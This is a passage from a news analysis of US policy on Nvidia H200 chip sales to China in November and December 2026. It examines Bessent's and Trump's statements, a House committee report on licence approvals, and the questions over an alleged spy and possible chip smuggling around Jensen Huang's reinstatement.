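On 23 November, Javers asked Trump about a *Times* report that she had been in contact with an officer of the ministry during the affair. Trump did not dispute it. "Well, who isn't in contact?" he said, adding that he himself had just been talking to the president of China.

There is a sensible argument in this. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and an executive who buys billions of dollars' worth of American chips could expect a visit from the ministry whether she wanted one or not, so contact alone does not make her an agent. But a president who meets his counterpart in public is a poor comparison for a businesswoman who meets an intelligence officer while having an affair with the head of Nvidia. Trump did not address the important question, which is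 what she told the officer.

### H200 sales after the talks

Bessent said after the talks that Washington's policy on H200 sales to China had not changed. He told CNBC that the administration had settled on the H200 as the level of chip China could buy and that the arrangement would continue as planned, according to *貝桑:習特會未談及黃仁勳 H200晶片仍可售華* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. When the interviewer, Sara Eisen, pointed out that Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s to China, Bessent answered that he did not expect the policy to change.

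He was talking about whether Washington allows Nvidia to sell the chips, which Nvidia can still choose not to do. Nvidia had announced earlier that week that it was no longer shipping H200s to China, and a spokesperson said on 20 November that shipments had stopped despite prior approvals, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Since the policy still stands, Nvidia could presumably resume shipments without a new one.

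Nvidia does not explain in its reported statements why it stopped. With Beijing restricting imports and Nvidia absorbing the 25% duty, the sales may not have been worth pursuing. Shipping chips to China would also have looked bad that month. Trump gave a simpler explanation on 23 November, calling the H200 "sort of semi-obsolete" and "not even a big market".

The licence applications suggest that chipmakers had expected a very big market. A House Foreign Affairs Committee report, released on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, found that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. As of 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications. The approved total is larger than the figure of nearly 580,000 for Nvidia's H200 alone because it also includes AMD's roughly comparable MI325X.

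The date in May is awkward for Nvidia because its August filing still described its licences as covering "small amounts". If the 580,000 H200s are part of the committee's total, as they appear to be, BIS had approved them more than three months before that filing. Nvidia's statement of 20 November again referred to "limited volumes", which describes what it shipped much better than what BIS allowed.

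The committee also named some of the approved buyers:

- Tencent and its subsidiaries: 150,000 chips
- Alibaba: 75,000
- Baidu: 43,000
- BYD: 4,000

The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. That does not by itself bar them from buying American chips, and all four sell mainly to consumers and businesses. But BIS's terms prohibit H200 sales to military end users, so BIS had to be satisfied that such a company would use 75,000 processors only for civilian work.

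BIS responded that the report showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress" about H200 licences. A spokesperson added that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said its "limited shipments" had been "legal and authorized". Neither answer addresses the complaint that the approvals were unwise.

#### Whether further limits are needed

"The proper chip restrictions are in place," Bessent said in the CNBC interview. "And the remote access has been curtailed." He was arguing that, after the remote access rule, the United States did not need to restrict sales of older chips any further.

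The second sentence was premature, because the rule had been in force for one day and data centres already serving Chinese customers had until February to get licences. But "curtailed" is more accurate than "block", which the Associated Press used in its report of the interview, since Chinese companies can still rent chips below the rule's threshold.

A bigger problem with the argument is that restricting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, as the rule does, does not make it safer to let them own H200s at home. If anything, a developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia will want H200s more, and each one it gets will be more useful to it. Bessent's position is easier to defend as a compromise in which China gets an older chip under licence while the United States tries to block its access to newer ones. He described it in roughly those terms on 15 November, when he said that "nothing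 above the H200s" could be sold to the Chinese.

It is also unclear how far Bessent's assurance can be relied on, because the Treasury does not issue the licences. In May, CNBC asked him about a report that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. He said it was "news to me" and called the matter "a Commerce Department function". By November he had more say over chip policy, but Commerce still decides each application.

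### Bessent's turn from spying to smuggling

On 15 November, before he left for Asia, Bessent said of Alice Huang on Fox News, "It doesn't matter to me whether she's a spy or not," according to The New Indian Express' *US Treasury chief wants answers soon from Nvidia* (2026). He wanted to know whether Nvidia had used shell companies to get round the export rules, and gave it ten days to answer.

On CBS's *Face the Nation* on Sunday 22 November, he said the administration still did not have its answers, although officials had contacted Nvidia's interim managers, lead directors and lawyers. He also used the phrase "kind of a canard" in that interview.

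The phrase could be taken to mean that the treasury secretary thought the spying allegation was untrue, since a canard is a false story. CBS News' *Bessent says we "need answers" on role Nvidia played* (2026) applied it in the headline to Alice Huang herself. Inquisitr's *Bessent withholds support for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia CEO* (2026) applied it to the affair, and reported that Bessent thought Nvidia's culture mattered more than one man's foibles. Bessent also said he assumed Jensen Huang "didn't know that she was an alleged spy", which would be strange to add if he had just dismissed the allegation. He most likely meant that the affair was a distraction, so the remark was probably not a denial by the US government that Alice Huang was a spy.

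The shift from espionage to smuggling puts Nvidia in a worse position. Huang may be the victim in an espionage case, and the important evidence is classified. In a smuggling case, the company itself is under suspicion, and the evidence is invoices, bank transfers and shipping records that investigators can demand and a court can examine. When CBS asked about Nvidia's reported habit of doing business on a handshake, Bessent also said that such evidence would exist, because there is "no such thing as an untraceable handshake deal" for deals of that size.

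If Jensen Huang did not know about Alice Huang's alleged intelligence work, that would be a good answer to the espionage accusation, but it would not answer the one about chip sales. A chief executive could be innocent of espionage and still have run a company that preferred not to know where its chips were going. Bessent asked whether responsibility for any violations lay with "malicious actors down at the bottom of the company" or went "all the way to the top".

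Some of Bessent's statements went further than the evidence. On 15 November he spoke of "seemingly illicit sales" that Nvidia might have pushed to "goose" its revenue, and a week later he referred to "the noncompliance". Neither the United States nor Singapore has announced that any Megaspeed chip reached China, and Nvidia maintains that it complied with the rules. Bessent conceded on CBS that a culture of noncompliance was only a possibility. His suggestion about revenue has some support, though, because the Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Inquisitr.

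The new emphasis was convenient for Bessent too. He had just negotiated with Beijing, and a smuggling case against an American company is easier to combine with a trade truce than an accusation that Chinese intelligence targeted its chief executive. It also kept attention on his rival, Lutnick, and away from what Trump did after officials reportedly warned him about Alice Huang. The *Financial Times* reported that four federal agencies had pushed Lutnick's Commerce Department to blacklist Megaspeed, and Bessent said "Commerce had the pen". The compliance questions are still reasonable. Whether restricted chips reached China matters more to American security than most of what has been published about the affair, and investigators have a much better chance of finding out.

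### Trump's answer and its critics

Bessent told CBS that the investigations should finish before anyone decided who would lead Nvidia. He had also urged the company to appoint an outsider. Trump had publicly called for Huang's return two days earlier. Nvidia reinstated Huang the next morning, two days before Bessent's deadline.

That morning Trump told Javers that the government had done "a very thorough investigation" and that Huang "did nothing wrong" apart from showing bad judgement in "somewhat unrelated incidents". Asked what the attorney general had told him about Huang's possible criminal liability over export controls, Trump said officials felt Huang "himself" was "exonerated", then added, "I don't know what word you want to use."

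It is hard to see how an investigation could already have reached that conclusion. A day earlier Trump's treasury secretary had said that the administration still lacked answers from Nvidia, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation of Megaspeed was continuing. Prosecutors may have found nothing against Huang personally while still having questions about his company, but they rarely clear someone halfway through a case, since a document or witness may turn up later. Trump did not name the officials who had reached this view.

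Trump gave an equally imprecise answer on diversion, saying that if Huang sells chips to somebody who then sells them on, "that's a problem that they may have into the future". He left out that a seller can be liable along with its customer if it knows the customer will pass restricted chips to China, which is why Bessent kept asking who at Nvidia had known.

Political Wire's *Trump Says Huang Is Excited About His ‘Second Term’* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that members of both parties objected to the reinstatement on national security grounds. Trump was unmoved, and said on 26 November that Huang was so happy to be going back that he called it his "second term".

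The House members who questioned Huang on 1 December "were not satisfied", according to *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (CBS News, 2026). The transcript runs to 253 pages. In it, Huang names Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration and says he cannot recall whether he deleted text messages he exchanged with either man (Mollman, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*, 2026).

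Lawmakers were trying to find out whether Alice Huang had influenced what Huang told the administration, and his texts to Trump and Lutnick could help show that. They might also show whether he discussed Megaspeed with Lutnick, whose department was deciding whether to blacklist it. If Huang did delete his copies, investigators would have to get the messages from Trump's phone or Lutnick's.

On 4 December, the day the committees released the transcript, Trump defended Huang again on Fox News. He conceded that Huang may have deserved the tough questions he had faced in the Senate the day before.
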